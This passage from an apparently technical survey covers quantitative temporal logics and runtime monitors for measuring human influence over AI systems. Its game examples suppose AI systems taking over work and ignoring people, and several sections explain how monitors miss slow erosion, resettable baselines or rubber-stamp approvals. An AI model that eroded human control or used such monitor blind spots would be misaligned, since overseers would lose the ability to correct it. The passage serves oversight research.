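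The values are most useful in conditional guarantees. Murano and colleagues give the example of utility companies that must keep an electricity grid stable as long as consumers stay within agreed limits. Under a yes-or-no formula, a single consumer who exceeds the limit once releases the companies from every obligation. In the robust logic, an implication has the value 1111 only if the conclusion's value is at least as high as the condition's. So if consumers exceed their limits in only finitely many rounds, the companies must keep the grid stable in all but finitely many rounds.

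A similar condition could apply to "if AI systems always follow the audit rules, people always keep a veto". Under the yes-or-no reading, the formula still holds if people permanently lose the veto after a single broken rule. Under the robust reading, if the formula has value 1111, finitely many violations of the audit rules could suspend the veto for only finitely many rounds.

This refinement doesn't make model checking fundamentally harder. Model checking takes polynomial time for robust ATL and is 2EXPTIME-complete for robust ATL*, as it is for ATL*. The values are coarse, though. A lapse of one round and a lapse of a million rounds both get the value 0111, and steady erosion gets the same value as late loss.

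### Grading strategies by quality and delay

*Strategy Logic* names strategies and assigns them to agents, so a formula can specify who chooses first and who can respond to whom. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) introduces a version in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1. Basic statements can also have values in that range, and users can combine values with functions of their choice, such as weighted averages. "There is a strategy" takes the highest value that any strategy achieves, and "for every strategy" takes the lowest. If people choose first, the value of "always h" is the highest minimum value of h that they can guarantee.

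In an example by Bouyer and colleagues, a carrier drone and a guard drone try to keep an object away from a hostile drone until they reach a rescue point. The formula's value is the smallest distance between the object and the hostile drone along the way, or 0 if they might never arrive. In a variant, the guard is a double agent that learns the hostile drone's plan. The formula lets the guard choose its strategy after the hostile drone has chosen, which can raise the value but never lower it.

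The same change of order could show how much people gain from knowing an AI system's policy in advance. In the game of heads or tails, people who choose first can guarantee a match only with value 0, but people who already know the AI system's choice can guarantee it with value 1.

*Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) instead reduces the value of a goal the longer it takes to achieve, using the same discounted "until" as LTL^disc. Different agents can have different discount functions. In one example, Ann and Bob vote on three job candidates one at a time and hire the first one they both accept. Bob wants to hire anyone quickly, and the value to him halves with each round. Ann is more patient and is also fully satisfied if they hire the second candidate, however late. If Ann rejects the first candidate and Bob accepts everyone, they hire the second, which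 is worth 1 to Ann and 0.25 to Bob. Bob would have got 0.5 from the first candidate but can't hire anyone alone. A patient AI system with a veto could have a similar advantage over people who need a decision soon.

This profile is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither voter can do better by changing strategy alone. But the formula Mittelmann and colleagues give for equilibria doesn't distinguish them from other profiles. For each agent, the formula takes the larger of the agent's actual value and 1 minus the lowest value the agent could get by switching strategy. The actual value is never below that lowest value, so the result is at least 1/2 for every profile. The version by Bouyer and colleagues avoids the problem because it can include a function that compares two values directly.

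The next table shows four of these measures for the version of the department game in which people can take departments back as long as they run at least three. The robust value is for "always w is at least 0.8". The last column gives the discounted value of "eventually people run all ten departments" with a discount factor of 0.95. The observed w is still 1 throughout.

| Round | Departments people run | Enforceable average of w | Robust value | Enforceable floor under w | Discounted full recovery |
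|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1111 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1111 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0111 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0111 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0001 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0001 | 0 | 0 |

In round 4, people can no longer respond quickly enough to keep w at 0.8 if the AI systems start to ignore them, so the robust value falls four rounds before the point of no return. The enforceable floor gives more gradual warning, and the discounted value shows how long a full recovery would take. In round 10, the robust value is still 0001 only because the AI systems are following people's wishes.

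This expressiveness increases computing time. Model checking for the logic of Bouyer and colleagues is (k+1)-EXPTIME-complete for formulas with up to k nested strategy quantifiers, so each extra level of nesting can add another exponential to the running time. With discounting and memoryless strategies, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### One value for a whole set of traces

A different approach is to evaluate all the traces a system can produce. In *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025), Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues use an automaton that reads traces. One rule computes a number for each run of the automaton on a trace, for example a long-run average. If the automaton can process the trace in several ways, a second rule combines the numbers from those runs. A third rule then combines the values of all the traces, for example by taking the worst, best or expected value.

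One of their examples is a server whose every stretch of uptime is longer than the downtime that follows. Its uptime, measured as the long-run fraction of rounds in which it is on, is therefore at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5 if the server is on for 1 round and off for 0, on for 2 and off for 1, on for 3 and off for 2, and so on. No trace that eventually repeats has this value, so a tester who tries only repeating patterns will never observe the worst case.

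In the department game, suppose people keep six departments and never hand over another. The worst long-run average of w is 0.6 and the best is 1. The expected average depends on how likely the AI systems are to ignore people. It is 0.96 if they ignore people in 10% of rounds, independently each time, and also if they decide once, with a 10% chance of ignoring people for ever. In the first case, almost every trace averages 0.96, but in the second, one trace in ten averages 0.6. The expected value doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal if people get only one history.

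Henzinger and colleagues also define a near-worst case, which counts only values that infinitely many traces share. This excludes isolated outliers, but a single excluded trace can be very likely, so the rule is risky for a specification about disempowerment.

The gap between the best and worst values measures how much is still undecided but not who will decide it. After people have handed over all ten departments, w can still average anything from 0 to 1, but the AI systems alone determine the average. To attribute the gap to people, we have to compare the sets of traces that result from different human strategies, and ATL makes this comparison within the formula.

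For a deterministic automaton and a finite-state system, an algorithm can find the worst long-run average over all traces in polynomial time. If the automaton is nondeterministic and gives each trace the value of its best run, this problem is undecidable.

### Opponents who might cooperate

ATL and the logics based on it evaluate a coalition's ability against every behaviour of the other agents, including behaviour that would hurt those agents. One objection is that this understates influence. A prime minister whose officials all refuse to cooperate can achieve very little, and a single voter can enforce almost nothing, yet we wouldn't say that they lack influence. In the warehouse, the robots can guarantee only 1/3 for each line, although there is no reason for ordinary traffic to block them every time.

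The objection is strong for individuals but weaker for people as a whole. If the coalition includes the officials, workers and soldiers, their cooperation is part of its strategy. In the scenario *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, though, AI systems take over their work, so the same outcomes come to depend on agents outside the coalition.

The main reply, which is the idea behind Oberman's guaranteed value, is that power held at another's discretion isn't secure. In round 10 of the department game, people get everything they want but can't guarantee any of it. A measure that assumed continued cooperation would give this society the same value as one in which people still ran every department.

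Bouyer and colleagues propose an intermediate approach, *rational synthesis*, which assumes that the other agents pursue their own known goals and settle into an equilibrium. The strong version gives the best value a coalition can guarantee in the worst such equilibrium, and the weak version gives the value in the best one. If the AI systems in the department game lose something whenever they ignore people, following people's wishes is their only best response, and the strong version gives people full value even in round 10. If the AI systems are indifferent, every behaviour is an equilibrium and the value drops to the worst case.

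This measure is fairer when people have good evidence about the other agents' goals, but if that evidence is wrong, it overstates how secure people are. The worst-case value requires no assumption about goals. For slow disempowerment, it is safer to report the worst case next to the value under cooperation. The difference between them is what people get only if the other agents choose to provide it. In the first version of the department game, this difference grows by 0.1 per round while the observed outcome stays perfect.

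Other assumptions exaggerate people's influence. A coalition of all people coordinates perfectly in these games, which real populations never do. Najib's logic also assumes that everyone can see the current state, but people often don't know what an AI system is doing. Mittelmann and colleagues note that dropping this assumption makes model checking for Strategy Logic undecidable in general, although some restricted cases remain tractable.

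## What can be computed and what can be monitored

Model checking tests a specification before a system runs by searching a model of the system for traces that violate it. A monitor checks the specification while the system is running, so it can use only the rounds so far. Discounting makes both tasks easier because it gives distant rounds little weight. Long-run averages and running totals give distant rounds full weight, so specifications that use them are harder to check and sometimes impossible to monitor.

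### From a discounted threshold to a finite automaton

In LTL^disc, the logic that picks out the worst discounted round, a formula can have infinitely many values. Almagor and colleagues show that we can still decide whether every trace of a model reaches a given value by using a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one round at a time.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a specification requires the discounted formula "always h is at least 0.5" to have a value of at least 0.9. We can check the specification on the earlier five-state model, which starts in Full control and can move through Trial and Delegation to Automation.

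1. The algorithm looks for a counterexample, a trace with a value below 0.9. If h first falls below 0.5 in round i, the value is 1 − 0.99^i, so a counterexample needs 0.99^i to be above 0.1.
2. This holds only up to round 229. The automaton therefore counts rounds from 0 to 229 and accepts the trace if h is below 0.5 in any of them. It can ignore everything later.
3. The algorithm pairs each of the five model states with each of the 230 counter values and searches these 1,150 pairs for a path to acceptance.

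It finds one in round 2, when the model can first reach Delegation, where h is 0.4. The formula's value on that trace is only 0.02, so the model fails the specification.

The same method works for nested formulas. The automaton's states are then claims such as "this subformula has a value above t", and discounting raises t in later rounds. If the specification uses h itself instead of the predicate, the shortfall needed to violate it rises from just over 0.1 in round 0 to just over 0.2 in round 69.

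With exponential discounting, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. The memory that the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the written length of the formula, the discount factors and the threshold. But the automaton has to count more rounds as γ approaches 1. In the example, it counts about 2,300 rounds if γ is 0.999 and 2.3 million if γ is 0.999999. Almagor and colleagues call this count polynomial in the length of the written numbers, but it grows exponentially, because each extra 9 adds one digit and multiplies the count by ten. Their complexity result still holds because it allows for exponential growth.

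The automaton is exact only for *lassos*, traces that eventually repeat the same stretch for ever. For example, "always, discounted eventually an audit takes place" has a value above 0 only if the gaps between audits stay below some fixed length, and no finite automaton can accept exactly the traces with this property. This doesn't affect the answer for a finite model, because if the automaton accepts any of the model's traces, it also accepts one that is a lasso.

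### Why averaging is costly

Someone who cares equally about two safeguards might want to average the values of two formulas. Ordinary LTL with such an average is still in PSPACE, and the branching-time logic DCTL combines averages with discounting in polynomial time. But Almagor and colleagues prove that adding the average to LTL^disc makes validity undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine, for every formula and threshold, whether the formula's value exceeds the threshold on all possible traces. Model checking also becomes undecidable.

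The proof uses *counter machines*, which are simple programs with two counters. A program can raise or lower a counter by one, test whether it is zero, and jump to another instruction. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind halts.

A trace can record a run of such a program. If instruction 3 is next and the counters x and y are 2 and 1, the trace contains the block 3xxy#, with one symbol per round. Ordinary LTL can check that the instructions come in a permitted order, but not that a counter has the right value in the next block, because the counters can grow without limit.

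Discounting turns a count into a value. On a block of i copies of x, the formula "x until_w not x" has the value w(i), which is different for every i. To compare blocks of lengths i and j, the proof computes two averages:

(w(i) + 1 − w(j))/2 and (w(j) + 1 − w(i))/2.

The smaller value is 1/2 if the block lengths i and j are equal, and less than 1/2 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, for example, blocks of lengths 3 and 4 give 0.495. Almagor and colleagues use such comparisons to build a formula that reaches 1/2 on some trace exactly when the program halts with both counters at zero. An algorithm for validity would therefore solve the halting problem.

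This rules out a general method, but some specifications with an average can still be checked. The average of two discounted "always" formulas about plain predicates is easy to check, because each formula's value depends only on when its predicate first fails, and very late failures hardly change that value. The proof that no general method exists relies on averages nested inside other temporal operators.

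In *Averaging in LTL*, Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel (2014) add averages to LTL without discounting, either over the long run or inside "until". They prove that no algorithm can compute or even approximate a formula's value in general.

Percentages cause the same difficulty. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn show that their past-majority operator makes model checking undecidable, even on finite traces and with "eventually" as the only other temporal operator. If a condition and its negation each held in at least half of the earlier rounds, the condition held in exactly half of them. They use this to build formulas that are true exactly when two events have happened equally often. A counter that starts at zero is back at zero exactly when it has gone up as often as it has gone down, so these formulas can test a counter for zero. Restricting where negation can appear around the percentage operators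 makes the problem decidable, even for full LTL.

### Accumulation that algorithms can still check

Boker and colleagues identify two decidable combinations of temporal logic with sums or averages. The first is LTL with assertions about lower and upper long-run averages. The second adds running sums and averages to a small branching-time logic with operators for the next round, "in some future, eventually" and "in all futures, always". Adding "in some future, always" or "in some future, until" makes the second logic undecidable. Even in the decidable cases, according to Almagor and colleagues, the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the system.

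The running-average formula for influence, "in every round, the average of h so far is at least 0.6", belongs to the decidable logic. A much simpler method can also check it by giving each state the weight h − 0.6 and searching for a path whose running total falls below zero. In the five-state model, the path from Full control through Trial and Delegation to Automation has running totals of 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, so it violates the formula in round 3. The same method works for the past-frequency formula, despite the negative result for percentage operators in general.

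*Mean-payoff parity games* are also decidable. The player must keep a long-run average payoff at or above a threshold while achieving a temporal goal. Each state has a number, and the player meets the goal if the largest number visited infinitely often is even. An algorithm can convert any LTL goal to this form by translating it into an automaton. The player could represent people and the opponent AI systems, with regular audits as the temporal goal. A winning strategy may be impractical, because the player may need unlimited memory to achieve the best average exactly.

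### Which thresholds an automaton can recognise

A set of infinite traces is *ω-regular* if a Büchi automaton can recognise it. This is a finite automaton that accepts a trace if it can visit certain states infinitely often while reading it. If the set of traces with a value of at least v is ω-regular, existing tools for yes-or-no specifications can handle the requirement that a trace's value be at least v.

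*Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) proves that for discounted sums and mean payoff, the set is sometimes ω-regular and sometimes not. For example, the set of traces on which the long-run share of rounds with full human influence is 1 is not ω-regular, because a finite automaton cannot distinguish lapses that become ever rarer from lapses that recur at a very low but steady rate.

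Their example for discounted sums uses a rational γ above 1/2. They construct a trace whose sum is exactly at the threshold, so after any number of rounds the verdict still depends on the remaining rounds. The amount still needed, relative to the weight of the remaining rounds, is different after every round. An automaton would have to distinguish all these amounts, which takes infinitely many states.

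The difficulty disappears if the threshold is *isolated*, meaning that no trace has a value within some fixed distance of it. For a discounted sum, the automaton can then stop reading once the remaining rounds have too little weight to move the sum across the gap around the threshold. For mean payoff in a deterministic automaton, which can process each trace in only one way, the verdict depends only on the group of states where the trace ends up.

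The five-state model illustrates both situations, because its possible mean payoffs are 0, 0.55 and the range from 0.9 to 1. A threshold of 0.7 is isolated, and "mean payoff at least 0.7" is equivalent here to "never enter Delegation". A threshold of 0.95 is not isolated, and an automaton would need unlimited memory to apply it, because it would have to compare how often the trace visits Trial and Full control.

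Verdicts at an isolated threshold are also robust to small measurement errors. With a threshold of 0.7, every trace still gets the same verdict if the estimate of h in each of the five states is off by less than 0.15. With a threshold of 0.95, an arbitrarily small error can change the verdict on some traces.

*Mean-payoff Automaton Expressions* (2010) extends the result about isolated thresholds to specifications that combine several long-run averages, for example by adding them.

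Comparing two histories by their discounted sums is harder. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) proves that this comparison is not ω-regular when 1/γ is not a whole number, which is the case for every γ strictly between 1/2 and 1. A discount factor of γ = 1/2 avoids the problem, but it gives round 10 a weight of only 0.001, so it is of little use for slow losses.

### What the first rounds reveal

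A monitor may not have a model of what comes next. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, analyse this situation with an imaginary "ghost monitor" that always knows which values the infinite trace could still have. They use it to classify measures:

- A measure is *safe* if the monitor can refute every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" after finitely many rounds.
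- It is *co-safe* if the monitor can do this for every false claim of the form "the value is at most v".
- It is *live* if, on every trace with less than the maximum value, there is a false claim of the form "the value is at least v" that the monitor can never refute. *Co-live* is the mirror image, with "at most".

The lowest value of h is safe, because once h has been 0.3, the minimum can't be higher than that. The longest delay between a request for an audit and the audit is co-safe, because later audits can't shorten a delay that has already happened. According to *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, discounted sums are both safe and co-safe. If any influence signal is possible, mean payoff is both live and co-live.

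When the weights of a discounted sum add up to 1, the first n rounds have a total weight of 1 − γ^n. The remaining rounds can add between 0 and γ^n, so after n rounds the monitor can compute the final value to within γ^n. The next table gives the possible final values for steady erosion, with γ = 0.99 for the discounted sum.

| Rounds observed | Discounted sum | Lowest value of h | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
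| 50 | 0.32 to 0.92 | 0 to 0.61 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.37 | 0 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.49 to 0.63 | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 1 |
| 500 | 0.502 to 0.509 | 0 to 0.007 | 0 to 1 |

The discounted sum converges slowly. If the specification requires at least 0.6, the monitor can't detect a violation until it has seen 227 rounds, by which time people have lost about 90% of their influence. If the specification requires at least 0.5, the monitor confirms after 264 rounds that the history meets it, because the early rounds have contributed enough to the sum, even though h is by then 0.07.

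The monitor can sometimes determine the value of the worst discounted round sooner. For steady erosion, discounted "always h" reaches its final value of 0.75 in round 69. The monitor can confirm this after 138 rounds, because every later round has a weight below 0.25 and even a total loss could not lower the value further. For the brief lapse, the monitor can determine the exact value immediately after round 50.

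A monitor cannot narrow down the mean payoff after any finite number of rounds, because mean payoff is prefix-independent. For the same reason, late losses count in full. With a discounted sum, the monitor's remaining uncertainty at the start of round n is γ^n, which is also the most that a loss starting in that round can change the value. A monitor can therefore determine the value almost exactly early on only if later losses barely affect it.

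Running averages and windows avoid this trade-off because each covers a finite stretch of the history. A monitor can detect any violation of the earlier running-average and window formulas in the round where it happens, but it can never confirm that an endless history will satisfy them.

Knowing the possible transitions also helps, because we can then compute the highest mean payoff that a trace could still achieve from each state of the five-state model. This is 1 in Full control and Trial, 0.55 in Delegation and Review, and 0 in Automation. The lowest of these values along a trace is its *safety closure*, the tightest upper bound on its mean payoff that a monitor can establish from finite observations. If people enter Delegation in round 10 and Automation in round 40, the closure drops from 1 to 0.55 and then to 0. These drops mark points of no return, which mean payoff alone does not reveal.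 If people stay in Full control and Trial, the closure remains at 1, and no finite observation can show whether their long-run average will be 0.9 or 1.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that any quantitative measure is the minimum of a safe measure and a live one. They also show that if a measure is both safe and co-safe up to some finite error, finite-state monitors can track it as precisely as users want. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a monitor can estimate a discounted sum to within 0.01 after 459 rounds.

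### A tool for quantitative automata

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) introduced *QuAK*, the first general software tool for analysing quantitative automata. It supports minimums, maximums, their long-run versions, and lower and upper long-run averages, but not discounted sums. It can determine whether some trace of an automaton reaches a given threshold and, where an algorithm exists, whether every trace does. It can also check whether a measure is safe or live, compute safety closures, and run as a monitor.

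For long-run averages, finding the best trace takes polynomial time even for nondeterministic automata, but finding the worst trace of a nondeterministic automaton is undecidable. Safety of a long-run average is decidable even for nondeterministic automata, although the known method may need exponential memory. For nondeterministic automata with discounted sums, it is not known whether any algorithm can decide if every trace reaches a threshold.

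A later version, described in *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025), also returns a lasso that demonstrates the result. For a specification about influence, the lasso would be a concrete history that people could inspect.

Ordinary quantitative automata can't compute the average delay before a request succeeds, because they have a finite set of weights and a delay can be arbitrarily long. *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds automata that start other automata. Each request starts a child automaton that counts the rounds until the request succeeds, and the parent averages the counts. For example, delays of 5 and 2 rounds give an average of 3.5.

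The same construction could measure the average length of dips in influence. A child would start whenever h falls below 0.5 and stop when h recovers. But the definition requires the parent to start infinitely many children and every child to finish. None of the four test histories meets both conditions, so none has a meaningful average. Such a specification needs a separate formula to check for permanent losses, such as "every dip is followed by a recovery".

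The extended tool can check whether some trace has an upper long-run average delay above a threshold. It is an open question whether any algorithm can do the same for the lower long-run average.

### Monitors for language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that temporal logic has become the main specification language in research on verifying language-model agents. It describes the robustness of signal temporal logic as a natural fit for robots and other physical systems. For agents that work in text, a monitor first has to determine which predicates are true of what an agent wrote or did.

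In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model labels each step with the predicates that hold, and a program called TRAC checks the labels against an LTL formula. After each step, TRAC rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, once an invoice arrives, "if an invoice arrives, someone eventually pays it" becomes "someone eventually pays it", and this requirement remains until the payment occurs, however many steps that takes. The verdict at each step is "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet settled".

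Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on records of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or carried out simple science experiments in simulated environments. TRAC with a small labelling model found violations more accurately than the largest language models did when they judged the records directly. Giving the largest models correct labels didn't reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order and timing of events.

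In a separate test, the models had to recognise that one event followed another. Smaller models became less accurate once about ten steps separated the events, and at longer gaps they did little better than chance. Frontier models handled this simple pattern but made more mistakes on a more complex one as the gap grew.

The first comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the researchers used TRAC with perfect labels to determine the correct answers. The judges also worked from descriptions in ordinary language, so any mismatch between a description and its formula counted against them. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have surpassed, so the gap may now be smaller. With correct labels, TRAC is guaranteed to report a violation only when no continuation can satisfy the formula, and no judge has this guarantee.

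Another version samples possible continuations and intervenes if a violation looks likely within the next three steps. It can choose among several sampled outputs, remind the agent of the rule or substitute a more cautious model's output. For each combination of agent and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without significantly reducing task performance.

TRAC's formulas are Boolean. Alamdari and colleagues define monitors broadly enough to allow numerical results too, but they leave quantitative properties to future work. One variant restarts a formula after each violation, so users can count how often an agent breaks a rule.

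A count of broken rules can miss a gradual loss of influence. Suppose a company's purchasing agent must never spend more than $10,000 without human approval. The agent could always obey this rule while the share of purchases that people decide falls from 90% to 10%.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a similar limit for monitors that check rules about what has already happened in a conversation. The monitors use a Boolean logic without arithmetic, so a bound on a rate over a rolling window needs either a finite encoding or a language that can compute with numbers. For the purchasing agent, "people decided at least 50 of the last 100 purchases" has a finite encoding, because a program needs to store only 100 yes-or-no entries. The monitor for cumulative-time STL already does this kind of counting.

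*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer language, metric first-order temporal logic, to study agents' tool calls on two existing benchmarks. This logic can refer to individual objects and time limits, and some versions can compute totals and averages.

### Checking and monitoring compared

The last column of the table assumes that the monitor has no model of how the trace will continue.

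| Formalism | Decidability of model checking | What the first n rounds reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, such as "always h is at least 0.3" | Decidable | A violation, as soon as it happens |
| LTL^disc | PSPACE-complete with exponential discounting | For discounted "always h", the value to within γ^n and sometimes exactly |
| LTL^disc with averages of subformulas | Undecidable | An ever narrower range, if every temporal operator is discounted |
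| Discounted sum | Polynomial time for deterministic automata, open for nondeterministic ones | The value to within γ^n |
| Mean payoff | Polynomial time for deterministic automata, undecidable for nondeterministic ones | Nothing |
| LTL with assertions about long-run averages | Decidable | Nothing about the averages |
| Running sums and averages | Decidable in a small branching-time logic, undecidable with "until" | The current sum or average |
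| Past-majority operator | Undecidable even with only "eventually", decidable with restricted negation | The current share |
| LTL with averaging operators | Undecidable, even approximately | Nothing about long-run averages |
| Mean-payoff parity games | Decidable | Neither the average nor whether the player meets the parity condition |

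## A combined specification worked through

Each formula so far misses some kind of loss that another one detects, so a specification for human influence probably needs several of them. The example below joins four clauses with "and". A monitor can detect a violation of any clause after finitely many rounds. The numbers are illustrative, and people adopt the specification in round 0.

- *Floor*: h is always at least 0.1.
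- *Tiers*: in any 100 consecutive rounds, h is below 0.5 in at most 20 rounds and below 0.3 in at most 5.
- *Reference*: the recency-weighted average of h, with γ = 0.95, is never more than 0.3 below the value of h in round 0.
- *Recovery*: whenever h is below 0.5, it returns to at least 0.5 within 10 rounds and then stays there for at least 20.

The tiers follow the pattern of the overvoltage limits that Chen and colleagues express in cumulative-time STL, and only the recovery clause needs a new formula.

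### Scoring a recovery

A self-driving car will sometimes leave its lane, for example when another vehicle crowds it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore replace "always in the lane" with a requirement to return quickly and then stay. For a condition φ, a deadline α and a duration β, their formula is

R(φ) = (not φ) until[0,α] (always[0,β) φ).

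The score is a pair of numbers. The first is α minus the number of rounds until φ holds again, and the second is the number of rounds φ then lasts, minus β. With α = 10 and β = 20, if φ fails for 4 rounds and then holds for 50, the score is (6, 30).

In one of their simulations, a delivery drone had to stay at least 1.5 metres from buildings but repeatedly came too close while climbing. In one of its worst episodes, it took 4.25 seconds to regain a safe distance, which it then kept for 9.8 seconds. With both limits set at 4 seconds, the score is (−0.25, 5.8). *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) adopts the same kind of score for communication networks.

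A pair with two positive numbers beats one with a negative number, however large that pair's other number is. But neither (6, 5) nor (3, 30) ranks above the other, since the first recovery is faster and the second lasts longer, so the semantics keeps both.

The formula applies only to the first recovery. If influence returns for one round, drops again and then recovers for good, "eventually[0,10] always[0,20) h ≥ 0.5" could still be true, but R is false because the first recovery doesn't last.

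"Always R" tests every round, including those in which nothing is wrong, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a requirement on each recovery. It therefore rejects any history in which a good stretch ends too soon, even if the recovery afterwards is perfect. In round 49 of the brief lapse, for example, h is 1 but stays there for only that round, so R is false and the score is (10, −19). The recovery clause avoids this by applying R only in rounds where h is below 0.5. The brief lapse then scores 9 for speed, and its durability has no upper limit.

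If influence never returns, the first number depends on where the record ends. On a record of 300 rounds, steady erosion scores (−221, −20) and late loss scores (−90, −20). Late loss has the better first number only because it starts closer to the end of the record.

### Which clause detects which loss

The table gives the first round in which a monitor can establish a violation. The last two histories are new. In one, h repeats a cycle of 22 rounds at 1 and 8 rounds at 0.45. In the other, h is 0.45 in every tenth round and 1 in the rest.

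| History | Floor | Tiers | Reference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 230 | 89 | 52 | 79 |
| Brief lapse | 50 | never | never | never |
| Late loss | 200 | 205 | 206 | 210 |
| Constant partial influence | never | never | never | never |
| Erosion that levels off at 0.5 | never | never | 112 | never |
| Eight shallow rounds in every thirty | never | 86 | never | never |
| One shallow round in every ten | never | never | never | 19 |

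Each of the four clauses detects something the other three miss. The full specification accepts only constant partial influence, and it detects steady erosion in round 52, when h is 0.59.

Some readers will object to rejecting the brief lapse, which only the floor does. Where a single round without influence can't do irreversible harm, the floor can be removed. The specification then accepts the lapse and still detects everything else it did before.

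The numbers also have to be chosen together, because one clause can make another redundant. With a floor of 0.3, the lower tier would have no effect, because h could never be below 0.3 without violating the floor. If the recovery clause required 50 good rounds instead of 20, the upper tier would be redundant too, because no history satisfying it could spend more than 20 of 100 rounds below 0.5.

The allowance in the reference clause matters most for erosion that levels off at 0.5, since no other clause detects it.

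| Allowed fall below the reference | First violation by erosion that levels off at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | round 70 |
| 0.3 | round 112 |
| 0.4 | round 182 |
| 0.5 | never |

With an allowance of 0.5, people can permanently lose half their influence without violating the specification. The result also depends on the reference. Constant partial influence passes because its reference is its own starting value of 0.6. It would fail in round 0 if the reference were full influence.

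### Testing whether people could recover

The recovery clause can be tested only after influence has fallen, when people may already have lost the means to restore it. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations "benchmark reversibility capacity", which means assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. This requires keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and places for deliberation. According to RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues are also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making.

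An organisation can test reversibility with a drill, switching off the AI systems in one department and counting the rounds until people run the department to the usual standard. The first number of the resilience score is the deadline minus this count. Suppose drills in rounds 0, 50, 100 and 150 take 3, 5, 8 and 12 rounds. With a deadline of 10, the scores are +7, +5, +2 and −2. They show that reversibility is declining, even if people get their way in every ordinary round and the measured h stays at 1.

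*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, and it treats permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A failed drill doesn't show that people have lost every such means. In late loss, a monitor can report in round 210 that people have missed the deadline, but it can't rule out a recovery in round 211.

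With the strategic operators introduced earlier, a formula can come closer to the definition: "people have no strategy that restores h to 0.5 within α rounds". This still doesn't capture the word "realistic", because a strategy may exist in the model yet cost more than any institution would pay. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places its "reversibility threshold" at the point where rebuilding human capacity would need such large and sustained investment that institutions have no rational reason to attempt it. A formula can include a limit on cost as well as on time, but somebody has to estimate both.

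### Errors in measuring influence

Suppose each measurement of h has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the difference between two successive measurements then has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Steady erosion lowers h by at most 0.01 per round, so nobody could see the decline by comparing one round with the next.

The reference clause is robust to this kind of error because it averages many rounds. With γ = 0.95, the error in the average is 0.05 × √(0.05/1.95) = 0.008. If erosion is 0.1% per round, each step is at most a fiftieth of the measurement error, yet the average is about 0.08 below the reference by round 100. This is well within the allowance of 0.3 but ten times the error in the average, so a monitor could report the trend long before a violation.

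Measurement error makes the recovery clause unreliable. Under constant partial influence, h stays at 0.6, but the measurement falls below 0.5 by chance in 2.3% of rounds. More than a third of these false dips are followed by another before 20 good rounds have passed, which violates the clause. Over 300 rounds, the monitor would wrongly reject this history more than four times out of five. Lowering the clause's threshold to 0.4 would reduce false dips to about one in 30,000 rounds, but the clause would then be slower to detect real losses. The better threshold depends on whether false alarms or late ones do more harm.

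Averaging doesn't help if the measurement becomes less accurate over time. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes measuring how often people override AI systems and what share of actions the systems initiate. It also predicts that human approval may become a formality. If h is the share of decisions with a human signature, it can stay at 1 even after the signers stop reading what they sign. Only a separate check would reveal this, such as submitting a deliberately bad recommendation to see whether they reject it.

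### A reference that moves

Organisations often compare this year with last year, so suppose a round is a month and an organisation resets the reference to the current value of h every twelve rounds. Under steady erosion, the recency-weighted average is then never more than 0.06 below the reference. From the third year, the average is above the reference because it lags behind the decline. After ten years, people have lost 70% of their influence and the clause has never come close to being violated.

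Oberman proves a similar result about a safeguard for AI advisers that permits a message only if it changes the probabilities of what the person does and what happens next by at most ε, the person's current reliance on advice. Every message passes, because advice affects only the fraction of behaviour that follows it. Messages keep passing as reliance grows, because the limit grows too. A cap that the conversation cannot change does limit how much guaranteed value people lose through reliance, but it doesn't undo harm already done.

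The reference should therefore stay fixed, although one set in 2026 may make little sense in 2076, when people might want influence over different things. A compromise is to let people revise it openly and count every downward revision against the same allowance of 0.3. Two downward revisions of 0.1 would then leave 0.1. To exceed the total, people would have to change the specification itself, which is harder to do unnoticed.

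### Losses hidden in an average over people

If h is an average over a population, a quarter of the people can permanently lose all their influence while everyone else keeps theirs. The average falls from 1 to 0.75, and all four clauses remain satisfied forever.

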